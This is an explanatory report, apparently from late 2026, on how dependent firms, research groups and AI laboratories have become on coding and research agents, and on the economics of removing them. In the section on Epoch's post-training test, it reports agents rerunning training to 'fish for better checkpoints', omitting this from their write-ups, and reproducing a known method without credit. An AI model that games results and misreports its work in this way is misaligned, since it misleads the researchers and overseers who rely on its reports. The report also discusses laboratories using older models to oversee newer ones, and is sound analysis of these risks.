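Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to a *human bottleneck*, a stage of work still done by people that limits how much of the agents' output a firm can use. Someone has to decide whether a change fits the product, review it, combine it with other changes and judge when the software is ready. If agents write ten times as much code but the same people do the rest at the same speed, much of the code has to wait for them.

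The strength of this limit depends on how well one input can substitute for another, which economists measure with the *elasticity of substitution*. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, as with left and right shoes. Above one, plenty of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other. The authors estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the work arriving from one stage and the human effort at the next, so extra code does little to make up for a lack of reviewers.

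In their model, if the work arriving at a stage is multiplied by A and the effort there by H, the stage's output is multiplied by

(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25 × H⁻³)^(−1/3).

The elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. With a weight of 0.75, 1% more incoming work initially raises the stage's output by about 0.75%, but further increases soon stop adding output.

| Incoming work (A) | Effort at this stage (H) | Output |
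|---|---|---|
| ×2 | Unchanged | ×1.43 |
| ×10 | Unchanged | ×1.59 |
| ×100 | Unchanged | ×1.59 |
| ×10 | ×2 | ×3.15 |

Once a firm produces ten times as much code, increasing that to a hundred times adds almost nothing to output, while doubling the effort at the next stage nearly doubles it. A firm with more code than it can review therefore gains far more from extra review than from another coding agent. It could hire more reviewers, but an AI reviewer costs less and works faster. Automating a late stage also helps more than automating an early one because fewer bottlenecks remain after it. In the model, doubling the lines of code raises releases by about 8%, while doubling pull requests raises them by about 25%.

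The numbers are rough. The authors fitted the two parameters to autocomplete alone, because it helps at only one stage, and assumed both are the same at every stage. Given autocomplete's 228% increase in lines, the formula predicts 9% more releases, close to the measured 10%. For interactive agents, it predicts far smaller gains in files, commits and pull requests than the study found. The authors take this as a sign that agents also help at later stages, and expect the bottleneck to keep moving towards the finished product as agents improve.

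Anthropic found that human review began to hold up its work as engineers produced more code, and it now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change before it can merge. The company tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Engineers had missed all of these bugs, so an AI reviewer can add to human review, but it would also have missed roughly two thirds of them.

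Reviewers outside the laboratories are under pressure too. GitHub recorded about one billion commits in 2025, and by mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, according to Anthropic. At that pace it would receive about 14 times as many commits in a year, and the number of people able to review code can hardly have grown that much.

Human approval limits how much work agents can do. Automating review lifts that limit, which can make the coding agent harder to remove. Google still had the limit as of April 2026, but the OpenAI team with the million-line repository lifted it by making human review optional. If the agents that write the code and those that review it share a fault, the firm may have no quick way to tell which changes to keep.

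### Developers who would not work without AI

METR has twice tried to measure how much AI speeds programmers up, both times by randomly allowing or forbidding AI on tasks from developers' own open-source projects. The first trial, from February to June 2025, produced the 19% slowdown mentioned earlier (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Coding agents were new then, so that result is now mainly of historical interest.

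The second trial began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. Ten of its 57 developers had taken part in the first trial. For those ten, METR estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 new recruits, the estimate was a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase, so both intervals include zero.

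The estimates are probably too low, because the 30% to 50% of developers who held back tasks tended to hold back the ones AI helped with most. One developer avoided any issue that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks. Six take 10 hours each with or without AI, and the other four each take 20 hours by hand but 2 with AI. Doing all ten takes 140 hours by hand and 68 with AI, a saving of 51%. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, it finds no saving. METR thinks only a minority of tasks and developers were missing, so the real bias is probably smaller, though in the same direction.

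Other problems made the results harder to interpret. Some developers did not finish the tasks that METR assigned to the no-AI group, and one developer finished none of them. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR believes developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data only very weak evidence of how much more.

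The refusals, like the timings, are uncertain evidence of dependence, because pay was cut from $150 an hour to $50. METR thinks developers refused mainly because they expected more from AI, and partly because of the lower pay. It could have separated the two effects by offering some developers the old rate. The trial shows that many programmers dislike working without AI, but not how much they would need to be paid to do it.

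Microsoft's researchers decided against a trial that would take the assistant away from some engineers. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) explains that this would disrupt the engineers' work and push them towards other tools. It would also measure "the cost of losing a tool rather than the benefit of having one". That cost is what matters for dependence, and it could be larger than the benefit if engineers have reorganised their work around the tool.

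One study tracked 16,223 Microsoft engineers over 43 weeks of 2025 and compared each engineer's output in weeks with different levels of Copilot use. In the weeks when engineers used Copilot most, they completed 40.5% more pull requests than in weeks when they did not use it, after adjusting for time spent coding and browsing. In weeks of moderate use, the gain was 39%. Engineers may have saved Copilot for weeks with suitable work, which would exaggerate its effect, although the result held up in several checks. About a third of the weeks in the data had no recorded Copilot use, so many of these engineers could evidently still work without it, though the records did not cover rival assistants or Copilot's command-line version.

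### Indispensable to developers, but to customers?

Developers may feel unable to work without agents even if their customers would barely notice the difference. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* (2026) argues that developers depend on coding tools more than the evidence of their benefits justifies. Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months, and its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said the spending had not led to a measurable increase in projects or productivity. Amazon closed an internal leaderboard of AI use because employees were running agents excessively to climb it, which shows that heavy use can reflect what a company rewards. The article is right that wanting to keep a tool does not prove the tool is valuable, but it exaggerates in saying that METR could not repeat its study, since 57 developers took part in the repeat.

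Demirer and colleagues found something similar in app stores. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, and new Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. But total use of new apps did not rise. They added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and the totals were flat or falling on Apple's, Google's and Chrome's stores. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025.

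The authors cannot tell whether the extra apps are poor or users are not finding them. Either way, if agents disappeared and the number of new apps fell back to its old level, most phone users would lose little.

This changes the estimate of how much output would be lost by removing an agent. A developer who goes back to the original number of commits from 2.8 times that number loses 64% of them, but one who goes back to the original number of releases from 1.3 times that number loses only 23%. If the firm in the earlier illustration lost output at these rates instead of 60%, its threshold for stopping a suspect agent would be 42% when counting commits and 18% when counting releases. A manager who judges the company by how much code it produces may therefore keep a faulty agent that customers would hardly miss.

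New apps are also where dependence is least likely to appear, because few people rely on a product that came out last month. The study measures new apps, not repairs to old ones, and does not cover software that companies write for themselves, such as a bank's payment system. A bank's customers would notice if nobody could fix that system, but not if the bank wrote fewer new programs. The bank could lose the ability to fix it if agents had written most of the code and its engineers no longer understood how it worked. The release figures depend on the assumption that developers can return to their old pace, which is less likely the more of the existing code agents have written.

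Agents can also become hard to remove before customers see any benefit. Engineers and their managers decide whether to keep a coding agent, and they are the first to suffer if it is withdrawn, through late projects and unhappy staff. Hua's developers coped easily with the loss of Fable 5 because they could switch to another model. If their employers had withdrawn every agent, as METR did for half of the tasks in its trial, many would probably have objected or looked for another job, regardless of whether app stores showed any benefit to customers.

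## How far do researchers and AI laboratories rely on agents?

Researchers write a lot of code, and agents help them with it much as they help programmers. Research conclusions are harder to check than programs, which can be tested, because researchers often have to repeat much of the work to tell whether a conclusion is right. How hard an agent is to give up depends on whether it searches and summarises existing literature, runs experiments, or produces results that people could not have reached in the time available.

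Search agents are the easiest to give up, because researchers can go back to searching databases and reading the papers themselves, and may need to do some of that anyway. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers and asked researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. The graders were impressed by the agents' literature reviews. But the agents' papers cited fewer works than the human papers did, 36 compared with 69 in one case and 16 compared with 52 in the other. A shorter list can be better, but someone who has read only the agent's summary can't judge whether it is.

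Agents that run experiments are harder to give up because they let a research group attempt more. The agents in the same study debugged rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments by themselves. A group that had planned its work around such agents would have to drop some of that work if they stopped, like the insurance firm whose clerks could process only 1,000 of its 2,500 weekly claims. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. The company's researchers also had much more computing power by then, so agents may explain only part of the increase.

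### Results that people could not have reached in time

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical problem about the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours. They proved that the equations can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. If every agent ran throughout, they worked 880,000 hours in total, about as many as 440 people work in a year. An agent may get much less done in an hour than a mathematician, but nobody could have assembled 10,000 mathematicians for four days.

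Mathematicians normally accept a proof after other experts have read it line by line, which can take months or years. A computer-checked proof replaces most of that reading. Its author, human or AI, writes the theorem and every step of the argument in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier steps. To prove that the square of an even number is even, for example, the author writes the number as 2k and its square as 2 × 2k². The checker confirms that this uses the definition of "even" correctly and that the algebra is right. It checks a proof with a million steps the same way, and it rejects the whole proof if any step fails.

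People can therefore accept a theorem without following the argument or trusting the agents that wrote it. They have to trust the checker, whose essential part is a fairly small program that mathematicians use for every proof, and confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. If the statement had accidentally allowed a force that was not smooth, the agents would have proved a different and perhaps much easier theorem, and the checker would still have accepted the proof. But the statement and its definitions are far shorter than the proof, so a few experts can read them closely.

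If OpenAI withdrew all 10,000 agents, mathematicians would still have the checked proof, but they would get the next result more slowly. If nobody understood why the proof works, they would also struggle to build on it. Even the people closest to the problem were already using AI. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of blow-up with no outside force, also produced with heavy AI assistance. Terence Tao discusses it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). This looks like class dependence, since at least two companies' models can contribute to such work.

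### Checking agents' work in a biology laboratory

Most sciences have nothing like a proof checker. A biologist's result depends on how someone measured the animals, cleaned the data and chose the calculation, and a plausible number can come from a bad method. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 study by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, followed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks. It examined auditing an agent after it finishes, monitoring it while it works, and steering it beforehand with instructions and limits.

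One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The laboratory normally averages each fly's speed, then averages across the flies. An agent returned figures within the allowed margin, so anyone checking only the output would have accepted them. When the team reviewed the agent's steps, they found it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". For example, if three flies moved at 6, 10 and 14 millimetres a second, the average would be 10. An agent that happened to pick the second fly would get the right answer, but picking the first would give a figure 40% too low.

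Auditing caught this mistake, but reading an agent's steps can take a long time. In another study that Passi and Singh describe, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, while answering one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. A user could ask the agents to explain themselves instead, but these explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

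Live monitoring leaves even less time to read, so the person needs a few signs that reveal trouble quickly. In a task about how flies walk, the lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. The two lines should rise and fall alternately, and if they don't, something has already gone wrong. But a serious error may not show in the plot. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the lines still alternate. The team applied such checks to finished runs rather than watching agents continuously, so the example shows how hard it is to choose a good sign, but not how well people would use one under time pressure.

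Steering failed in a different way. A short prompt left the agent to choose much of the method itself, and it could choose badly. When the scientists wrote a long prompt with intermediate steps and helper code, they did much of the thinking for the agent. The project's supervisor worried that this would "smuggle a solution" into the test. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt but used fewer tokens (the units of text that determine what a model costs to run).

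All three practices needed someone who already knew how to do the analysis. The team recognised the single-fly shortcut because they knew the proper procedure, and they could have done the work themselves if the agent had stopped working. A laboratory that kept the agent but lost those people would have no fallback, and would probably accept the wrong method whenever the number looked right.

### Can agents do AI research on their own?

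AI companies say they are building automated AI researchers, and two tests in 2026 measured how close agents had come to that goal. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one in which the research group Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new method of *post-training*, the further training a model receives after it has learned from a large body of text. A recent paper by human researchers had introduced a successful method, SDPO, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither Fable 5 nor Sol had seen the paper or had internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments (a GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI chip).

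Epoch measured how much of SDPO's improvement over a strong existing method each agent achieved. For example, if the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a new method that scored 51.5 would have achieved 15%. Sol achieved 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared the methods after similar training times and excluded gains that broke the rules. Fable 5 achieved 2%, according to Owen's full report of the same name. Sol's small gain seems to have come from copying methods it already knew.

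Both agents also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, and Fable 5 described some reruns in its own notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If a method does nothing and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will still show a gain of about 1.5 points on average. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Anyone using these agents for research would therefore have to check all of their results, which would use up much of the time saved.

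Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, so these agents had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying one out. Epoch's test covers only one invention. Matching SDPO is also a high bar, because it is a success picked from many human attempts, most of which presumably failed.

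Kirgis and colleagues set a broader task, based on two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. The team gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing credits. An author of each human paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would, on a scale from 1 to 6. The agent's papers scored 2 and 1, both clear rejections.

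The agents handled the engineering well but failed at deciding what to investigate and when to change course. They overcame every technical obstacle except one software bug, which the researchers repaired. Nine of the 11 collaborators who predicted the agents' failures had expected them to get stuck in errors they could not fix. The agent on the personas question planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected their drafts, often for the same reasons the human graders later gave, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

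Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and had their own answers to the same questions. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways when the test was repeated on one of the papers. Unlike Epoch, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their data. The agents had given up attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

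### Why AI laboratories use agents so heavily anyway

By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was spending more than $600 a day on computing to run agents, according to Fortune (2026). Spending that much suggests that the agents are useful. OpenAI also reports that Codex produces 99.8% of the tokens its staff generate each week. That share is weak evidence of who does the important work, since an agent can produce thousands of tokens while a researcher makes one decision.

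These figures are compatible with the failed tests because AI research consists of many different jobs. Epoch AI lists more than sixty, in six categories. Agents do best when success is measured by a number. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs in which agents tried to train a small language model faster. Kirgis and colleagues list this work among the tests where agents beat a human baseline, but Prime Intellect doubts that all the resulting methods would work in real model training. At OpenAI, agents mostly write code, run evaluations, fix infrastructure and monitor training, and do little high-level planning. A human still had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

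Everyday research work falls somewhere between the two. Epoch also tested agents on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models scored 65% on average. A draft that is two thirds right can save a researcher time only if they can find and fix the rest.

METR has tried to measure the combined effect on a laboratory. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains METR's conclusion that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March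 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

These estimates give a rough idea of how much progress Anthropic would lose without AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, removing AI would reduce the pace from 2 to 1.2 times the old level, a loss of 40%.

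| Current pace (old pace = 1) | Pace without AI | Progress lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 18% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 40% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 53% |

The table's estimates depend on the 80% guess being right and on researchers being able to return to their old methods at once. If they could not, the loss would be larger. Even so, the middle estimate is well below the seven eighths of its merged code that Anthropic would lose if it returned to its 2024 pace. Kwa, a METR researcher, offers one way to think about the gap. If researchers once spent half of their time on work other than coding, and need both kinds of work in fixed proportions, then even instant coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold increase would mean either that the other work has sped up too or that much of the new code is worth less than the old. In a published version of this argument, METR (2026) suggests that agents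 may write a lot of low-stakes code worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code.

AI's role is still growing. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says people now make only a single-digit percentage of the directional decisions in its research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Both can be true, because the few decisions people make may determine what the others are about. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

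### Laboratories depend on the models they have to judge

A bank that doubts its agent can investigate it using people and tools independent of the agent. This is harder for an AI laboratory, because the people who must judge a new model use its predecessors to build, test and monitor it. OpenAI has said that GPT-5.6 Sol saved researchers several weeks by helping to post-train a smaller model. Clark (2026) writes in *Automating AI Research* that AI developers also increasingly have AI write tests and check code. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 describes more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), alongside testing by human experts. That is a large effort, but GPU-hours do not show what share of the safety work the automated search did.

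Suppose human testers find 60% of a new model's serious faults and an older model finds half of the rest, so that together they find 80%. If the laboratory starts to distrust the older model and withdraws it, the share of faults missed doubles from 20% to 40%, just when it most needs careful testing. If the laboratory keeps the older model, that model may be unable to recognise any faults it passed on to the new one by writing its training data. The laboratory would then find only 60% of such faults while believing it had found 80%.

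A laboratory that stops its agent loses some of its oversight as well as the output that the firm in the earlier illustration lost. This gives even a cautious manager a reason to keep a suspect model running. The laboratory could fall back on an older model, but that would be less capable and might have the same fault. It could use a rival's model, but would have to expose confidential work to a competitor. Stopping would also let rivals get ahead, which is one reason some laboratory leaders want rules that slow everyone down together.

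Outside reviewers offer a more independent check, but they depend on the laboratories in other ways. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public has to take much of METR's conclusion on trust. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that METR (2026) published in June. Reviewers also use AI. Anthropic gave METR free tokens for its assessment, which METR used mostly for data analysis. Kwa says that Claude, but no second person, checked the mathematics behind the estimate of how much Claude speeds up research.

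Private access can still change what the public learns. Anthropic wrote in a public report in August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. After reading that version, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

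Agents are still poor at deciding what to test, which is an essential part of this work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems and had its own researchers score them. The researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Laboratories therefore still need people who can design good tests. As long as they employ enough such people, they could go on judging new models without agents, though more slowly and with fewer tests.

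## Which business operations are coming to rely on agents?

Agents suit customer service, IT operations (including cyber defence), and payments or trading. An AI laboratory that lost its agents could continue testing models at a slower pace, but many businesses have less freedom to slow down because customers are waiting for an answer, attackers are looking for a way in, or prices are changing many times a second. People could take back some of these operations much more easily than others.

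The table compares the three fields on the properties that predict that agents will be adopted early and be hard to remove. The entries are rough judgements for a large firm.

| Property | Customer service | IT operations and cyber defence | Payments and trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap checking | Fairly; customers notice many wrong answers | Partly; tests can miss how systems interact | Easy for amounts and prices, hard for whether to buy at all |
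| Reversible errors | Mostly, with a refund or an apology | Partly; undoing a security update reopens the flaw | Often for purchases, rarely for trades |
| Digital tools | Yes | Yes, except on some old equipment | Yes |
| High value | Low per conversation, high in total | High | High |
| Speed | Customers can wait minutes or hours | Attackers set the pace | Under a second in electronic trading |
| Volume | Millions of conversations a month | Thousands of newly found flaws | Millions of trades a day |
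| Human fallback | Firms can still hire one | Scarce | None for electronic trading at today's volume |

### Why customer service can go back to people

Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, is the best-known example of a firm that gave support work to AI and then brought people back. Its AI assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month in early 2024, about two thirds of customer chats, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said at the time that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time staff, and that an average of 3,000 people at outsourcing companies had handled support until then.

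The assistant therefore took two thirds of the chats but did less than a quarter of the work. It probably got the short, simple questions, and human staff may also have spent much of their time on calls and emails. A firm that judges its reliance on an agent by the agent's share of conversations can easily overestimate how many people it would need to replace the agent.

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had focused too much on cost, that quality had suffered, and that customers should always be able to reach a person. Sacra reports that Klarna then introduced a "VIP" tier of human support and tested "Uber-like" staffing, which lets it add people when demand rises without rebuilding a large permanent team.

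Klarna kept the assistant, however, and gave it more work. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said it was doing the work of 853 full-time staff, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). By these figures, the assistant's workload grew by 22% in the same year that Klarna became known for bringing people back. A year later the company announced another assistant, which helps with shopping, returns and bookings.

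Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its plans more fully. In July 2025 it said it would cut 45 jobs because a new voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The staff union replied that calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and having team leaders answer phones. In August, while the people who knew the work were still there, the bank apologised, accepted that it still needed the jobs and let the employees keep them.

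Salesforce, which sells AI customer-service agents to other companies, has cut its own support staff much more deeply. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that the number had fallen from 9,000 to about 5,000. The company said it had moved hundreds of employees to other departments and no longer needed to fill support jobs when people left. Those who moved could return in an emergency, but their knowledge of the products will gradually become outdated.

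Klarna did not need to rehire former employees because the outsourcing companies it used serve many clients and have a large pool of trained workers. A newcomer can probably learn to handle refunds and late payments within weeks, and most customers can wait a day or two for an answer while a firm finds more staff.

This fallback will shrink if most of the outsourcers' clients move to agents. Flexible staffing also works better when one company has a busy week than when a major AI supplier fails and many companies need the same workers on the same day.

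A firm can also lose the ability to work without AI while keeping people in charge of every conversation. L'Oréal, the cosmetics company, gives AI tools to its human advisers. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) describes an adviser who used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to issue a discount code and now types a request. Handling time per case has fallen by 64%.

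How much L'Oréal would be affected by losing its AI tools depends on how it uses the time they save. Suppose 100 advisers could handle 1,000 cases a day without the tools, and 36 could handle the same number with them. If the firm kept all 100 advisers and took on no extra cases, it could lose the tools and still answer every customer. If it kept only 36, or kept 100 and let the caseload grow to 2,800 a day, losing the tools would leave 64% of customers without an answer. In either case, the old screens would also have to work, and advisers would have to remember how to use them.

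When a customer-service system makes a mistake, the harm is often small and can be repaired with money. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 after the airline's chatbot gave wrong advice about a discounted fare. An agent that repeated such a mistake with a million customers would do far more damage, but the firm could still stop it and compensate them. Because removing a support agent is this manageable, a firm has little excuse for running one it seriously doubts.

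### Why cyber defenders are short of time

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to break into a system. Leading AI models found thousands of vulnerabilities within a few months of 2026, according to *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026). The models can help defenders find and repair flaws, but they can also help attackers exploit the same ones.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said on 22 November that this race leaves companies less time to test their patches, as Silverman (2026) reports in *Microsoft President Warns of More Tech Outages in Coming Months*. Four days earlier, the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had made the same point, saying that engineers used to have weeks to test and install a patch but now often have to repair a flaw while attackers are already exploiting it (IT之家, 2026, *微软纳德拉示警*, a Chinese report of the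 event).

An example with invented figures shows why a sensible firm might skip testing a patch. Suppose the patch has a 1% chance of causing an outage if the firm installs it at once, and a 0.1% chance after two weeks of testing. An outage costs $1 million and a break-in costs $10 million. Testing then saves an average of $9,000 in outage costs, so it is worthwhile only if waiting adds less than 0.09 percentage points to the chance of a break-in. If AI tools raise that added chance from 0.05 to 0.5 percentage points, waiting costs an average of $50,000 to save $9,000, and the firm should patch at once.

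The firm will also have many more outages. It could expect one in about eight years with ten fully tested patches a month, but one every month with a hundred untested patches a month.

Agents can relieve some of this pressure by writing, testing and installing patches faster than people can. *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Nadella said Microsoft's AI tools find flaws at "breakneck" speed and the company has to deploy fixes "instantaneously". If a person must approve every patch, that person becomes a bottleneck, as in code review. A backlog of unapproved patches can do more harm than a backlog of unreviewed code, because the firm may lose data as well as time.

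If a security team stops using an agent, attackers can still use theirs. They would go on finding flaws at the new pace, so a team that returned to its old methods would be less safe than when it last used them. Regulators cannot order attackers to pause while the team recovers, so the harm from removing the agent includes whatever attackers could do in that time. Customer-service managers do not face this problem. Klarna's customers, for example, would not ask harder questions just because its assistant was offline.

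Some equipment cannot be patched. Nadella's examples in Technopolis News' *Satya Nadella says much of US critical infrastructure is unpatchable* (2026) are firmware (software built into devices), data-centre chillers, and heating and ventilation systems, many of them connected to the internet. An operator can have an agent watch these devices and block attacks, which may come too fast for a person to stop. The operator could also disconnect some of the devices and have staff run them on site, which would be slower and more expensive but would preserve a fallback that needs no AI.

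An accident in July 2024 showed how important IT technicians can be, though it involved no AI agents. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers and withdrew it after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Many had to be repaired by hand, so recovery depended on how fast the technicians could work. A firm that had replaced its technicians with agents would have had serious difficulty recovering, especially if the agents ran on the crashed computers.

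There is much less evidence on how far firms rely on agents for this work than for customer service. Nadella and Smith discuss how quickly flaws can be found and repaired, but not how many patches agents install without approval or how many people could take over from them. Microsoft also sells security products, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger. The routine system checks in Anthropic's usage study are weak evidence too, because an agent that monitors computers is easier to give up than one that repairs them.

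### The outages of November 2026

Several large organisations suffered outages within a week in November 2026. The evidence so far does not suggest that an AI agent directly caused them, though many people suspected AI.

Microsoft's outage began at 16:20 UTC on Thursday 12 November and lasted until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). Deutscher says 450 million people lost access to their email. Britain's National Health Service was without email and Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, for much of Friday. In its first explanation, Microsoft blamed a network upgrade and described the failure as "not related to cyber or AI / agents", according to the text reproduced in Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* (2026).

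Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, traces the failure to a hidden defect in the version of Windows on the servers that connect users to Exchange Online, the company's email service. The defect made servers stop responding under heavy load. That day, planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Microsoft had shifted Teams traffic onto the same servers, and North America was at its busiest. As servers failed, the system automatically redistributed traffic, which generally puts more load on the remaining servers.

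On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped flights across the country. A fibre-optic cable, which early reports blamed, was only part of the cause. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports the explanation that the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress on 1 December. According to Bedford, technicians in El Dorado, Arkansas, tried and failed to install a new router in October. They returned in November and forced the installation through, although a flaw in the fibre-optic line was preventing the router from working properly. This flooded a backup copper line with messages, which spread through the network and disrupted radar and radio at 17 control centres. L3Harris, the contractor, blames an incompatibility between two types of router.

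Neither account involves an AI agent. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, attributed the recent outages to companies patching "on much larger scale" than before, but that is a weak explanation for these two. The FAA was replacing old equipment. Microsoft's maintenance may have included patching, and Smith mentioned a recent software update in explaining the outage, according to IANS's *Race to fix AI-exposed security flaws risks more outages, warns Microsoft* (2026), but he also said that the outage "was not linked to A.I." Hurried patching may still have caused some of the other outages that month, and it is a good reason to expect more.

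Hanna and Muldowney argue instead, in *Why is Everything Breaking?*, that companies have put off repairs to old software for years, and that the drive to adopt AI makes this worse by rewarding fast output and staff cuts. The people who understand the old systems leave, and nobody has time to maintain the software. This deskills the whole organisation, and it could happen even if AI wrote no faulty code. Hanna and Muldowney present no evidence that it happened at Microsoft or the FAA. They also doubt that private companies will publish proper investigations, though Microsoft had released a 15-page report eleven days earlier. They are right that outsiders have to rely largely on the company's own account.

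The outages are more useful as evidence about fallbacks. Microsoft's list of affected services includes its security product Defender, its device-management tool Intune and its AI assistant Copilot. A firm that planned to use Teams to coordinate its response to an email failure would have struggled to do so. An agent from another supplier would also have been little help if its job was to read and answer email. At the FAA, the backup line helped spread the fault it was meant to protect against.

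The FAA's one working fallback was to keep aircraft on the ground. This was safe, but it led to more than 12,000 cancelled flights by Deutscher's count. A company under attack can similarly disconnect its network, though a hospital or a bank can do so only briefly before the disconnection causes serious harm.

### What trading shows about work too fast for approval

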